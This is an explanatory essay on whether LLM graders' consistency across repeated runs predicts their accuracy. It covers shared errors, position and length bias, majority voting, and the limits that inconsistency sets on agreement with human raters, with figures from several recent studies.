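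In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley and colleagues found that each LLM judge was similarly consistent with itself but agreed with people much more. Three clinicians and four LLM judges rated a chatbot on five aspects of safety in each of 90 simulated conversations.

| Agreement between | Health answers in Rwanda | Suicide-risk conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same judge | 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
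| Different judges | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Clinicians | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Judges and clinicians | 0.22 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the Rwandan figures are mean quadratic kappas and the others are Krippendorff's alphas that treat all disagreements alike. In the last row, the judges are also compared with individual clinicians in Rwanda but with a consensus of three clinicians in the suicide-risk study. A consensus is steadier than one person's ratings. Still, the difference in that row is very large, and you couldn't have predicted it from the first row.

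The rubric may explain part of the difference. Bentley and colleagues gave clinicians and judges the same form, with 30 specific items such as whether the chatbot had provided a crisis resource. The clinicians practised with it beforehand. The Rwandan criteria were broader and left more to each rater's judgment.

Good overall agreement didn't rule out serious mistakes. The clinicians rated 106 cases by consensus as having a high potential for harm, and the judges missed between 16 and 24 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most. Its alpha across five runs was 0.97, so it would probably miss most of the same cases again.

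### Why repeated runs share errors

Two runs use the same model, prompt and rubric, so they are likely to share any misunderstanding of the task. Suppose the variation in a grader's scores has three sources: the real quality of the submissions, error that recurs in every run (such as giving a particular essay too much credit for its length), and error that changes from run to run.

The table compares two invented graders. For each grader, the errors are assumed to be unrelated to quality and to each other, and a single run's scores have a total variance of 1.

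| | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variance from repeated error | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Variance from changing error | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between two runs | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with quality, one run | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with quality, average of five runs | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with quality, unlimited runs | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The correlation between two runs is the share of variance they have in common. This includes the repeated error, so grader P gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. Quadratic kappa would equal this correlation if both runs had the same mean and variance. The correlation with quality is the square root of the share of variance that comes from quality, which is √0.60 = 0.77 for both graders.

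Grader P is more consistent than grader Q, but a single run of P is only as accurate as a single run of Q. Averaging five runs reduces only the error that varies between runs, so it helps Q much more. If a grader marks everyone one point too low, none of these correlations change, and averaging won't correct the error.

A preference for long answers is a plausible repeated error, since an answer has the same length in every run. Williams and colleagues estimated that each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, by 2.57 for Claude and by 3.38 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini rewarded length far more than the clinicians did, but not all of this is necessarily error, since longer answers may have been more complete.

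Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined a judge's errors more directly by writing answers whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 answers to science questions against ten-item checklists and got 85 of the 1,800 verdicts wrong. It marked 10.4% of the missing items as present and 0.1% of the present items as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the errors. Zhu ran the judge only once, so the study can't show which errors would recur, but errors this one-sided and concentrated are unlikely to be mostly random.

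Shared errors can also raise other reliability coefficients. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and got 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Independent errors at the same rates would have given an average KR-20 of 0.470. Claude's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the checklist look more consistent.

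### Judges that favour one position

A judge that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) looked for milder versions of this fault. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of paired answers.

They measured consistency by repeating the same comparisons three to five times at temperature 0 and calculating Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, which they call test–retest reliability. They turned off caching so that the software couldn't return a stored verdict. They measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores order should choose the first answer half the time, so they defined the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer won.

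The table shows four of the judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which swapping the answers changed the verdict.

| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |

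Qwen and Gemini Flash were the two most consistent judges and also the two most biased. But consistency doesn't require bias, since six other judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a bias of 0.06 or less.

The published bias figures don't seem to match the paper's definition. If swapping the answers changes 18.9% of a judge's verdicts, and the judge favours the first answer each time, the first answer wins about 59.5% of all comparisons. By the paper's definition, the bias is then 0.095, about half the published 0.192. The published figure may be the gap between the two positions' win rates (59.5% − 40.5% = 19%), or ties may have affected it. The last column shows the effect of position without this uncertainty. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when given the same comparison again, but it changed nearly one verdict in five when the answers were swapped.

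The effect was larger on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively better. Swapping changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts, although its test–retest reliability was still 0.979. Its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289.

The repeated runs didn't reveal position bias because the answers were in the same order each time. If the researchers had shuffled the order before each run, the bias would have appeared as inconsistency. Norman and colleagues recommend checking for position bias whenever test–retest reliability is above 0.95, but a judge with lower reliability can be biased too. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, had a reliability of 0.916 and a position bias of 0.094.

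### Does a more consistent grader agree better with people?

Xue and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy in *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (*Educational and Psychological Measurement*, February 2026). They had five LLMs repeatedly score answers from a science assessment and from an open collection of student work. Consistency within a model wasn't associated with accuracy. Agreement between different models was lower, but it was strongly and positively associated with accuracy.

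The models' run-to-run agreement was generally almost perfect, and it varied too little between models to explain much of the difference in their accuracy. This partly accounts for the first result.

The second result has a simple explanation. Two models that are each right on 90% of answers must both be right on at least 80%, so they agree at least that often. Two runs of one model can agree on every answer, whatever the model's accuracy. Models are also more accurate and more likely to agree when answers are easy to grade. But different models can agree and still be wrong if they share a blind spot, as all five judges seem to have done on demographic bias in Rwanda.

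The JudgeBench results cover a wider range of judges. Across the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues list, the correlation between test–retest reliability and kappa with the correct labels is 0.32, or 0.60 without Qwen 3 8B. Both figures are imprecise with so few judges, and excluding an outlier after seeing the results inflates the second. They suggest that consistent judges tend to be somewhat more accurate, but the exceptions are large enough to make consistency a poor basis for choosing a judge.

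*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen to 92.3%. But when each model's three scores were averaged, LLaMA's correlation with the average scores from nine people was only 0.275, and Qwen's was only 0.340. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. The people agreed with one another unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in their scores can't explain the gap.

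A majority vote over several runs should make little difference if most errors are repeated, as in *Rating Roulette*. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested this on 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematical reasoning to an AI assistant. Four models judged whether each student had met each of two or three criteria. The table shows kappas at temperature 1.

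| Model | Between its own runs | With people, one run | With people, majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

The two less consistent models agreed better with people than the two more consistent ones. Using seven runs instead of one raised kappa by at most 0.013, and Frohn found no significant gain in accuracy. He also reports that Xue and colleagues raised quadratic kappa by less than 1% when they took a vote over five runs of one model. A vote across their five different models did better, because different models share fewer errors.

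Combining different judges helped only a little in Rwanda. A simple average of the five judges matched the clinicians on one criterion. A weighted average matched them on five, one more than Claude alone. But Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so the weighted average might do less well on new answers.

### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Consistency doesn't prove that a grader is accurate, but a very inconsistent grader can't be accurate in a single run. Errors that change from run to run are unrelated to any outside standard, so they lower the grader's correlation with every such standard. The highest possible correlation between one run and a perfect standard is the square root of the correlation between two runs. This limit is 0.90 if two runs correlate at 0.81, and 0.50 if they correlate at 0.25.

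In the Sorbonne exam study, Mistral Pro roughly reached this limit. Its self-agreement of 0.36 implies a limit of about 0.60, and its two runs agreed with the doctors at 0.63 and 0.56. Its errors were largely unrelated from one run to the other, so the average of several runs should have agreed with the doctors much more closely than either run alone.

The correlation between two graders can't exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations. A less consistent grader can therefore agree better with a more consistent one than with itself, as Mistral did with the doctors. *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* claims that a model's consistency with itself is an upper bound on its agreement with other models. This holds when both graders are equally consistent, but not in every case.

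When a grader's ratings are very noisy, reducing the noise can improve agreement with people. *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* had LLMs rate how clearly the meanings of Chinese compound words follow from their parts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised Krippendorff's alpha for DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the first part from 0.178 to 0.754. By the square-root rule, that raises the limit on its agreement with people from about 0.42 to 0.87. Ratings at the lower temperature generally matched human ratings better. The exceptions involved Qwen-plus, which was already fairly consistent at 1.0 and so had less room to improve.

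In Rwanda, more consistent judges would have agreed with clinicians only slightly more. If we treat the average kappas as correlations, removing all run-to-run noise would raise agreement only from 0.22 to 0.23 (0.22 / √0.90). Removing the clinicians' noise as well would raise it to about 0.41. These estimates are rough, because quadratic kappa also falls when judges are harsher or more lenient than the clinicians. But most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences in how judges and clinicians assess the answers.

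Those differences aren't necessarily the judges' mistakes. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of research on AI grading of language learners, points out that matching human scores shows only that a model scores like people do. Some models in the studies it covers gave scores similar to experts' while relying on different features of the text. The clinicians in Rwanda may have had their own biases, since their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when another clinician had written the answer. A judge that matched them perfectly would copy that preference, whether or not the clinician-written answers were better.
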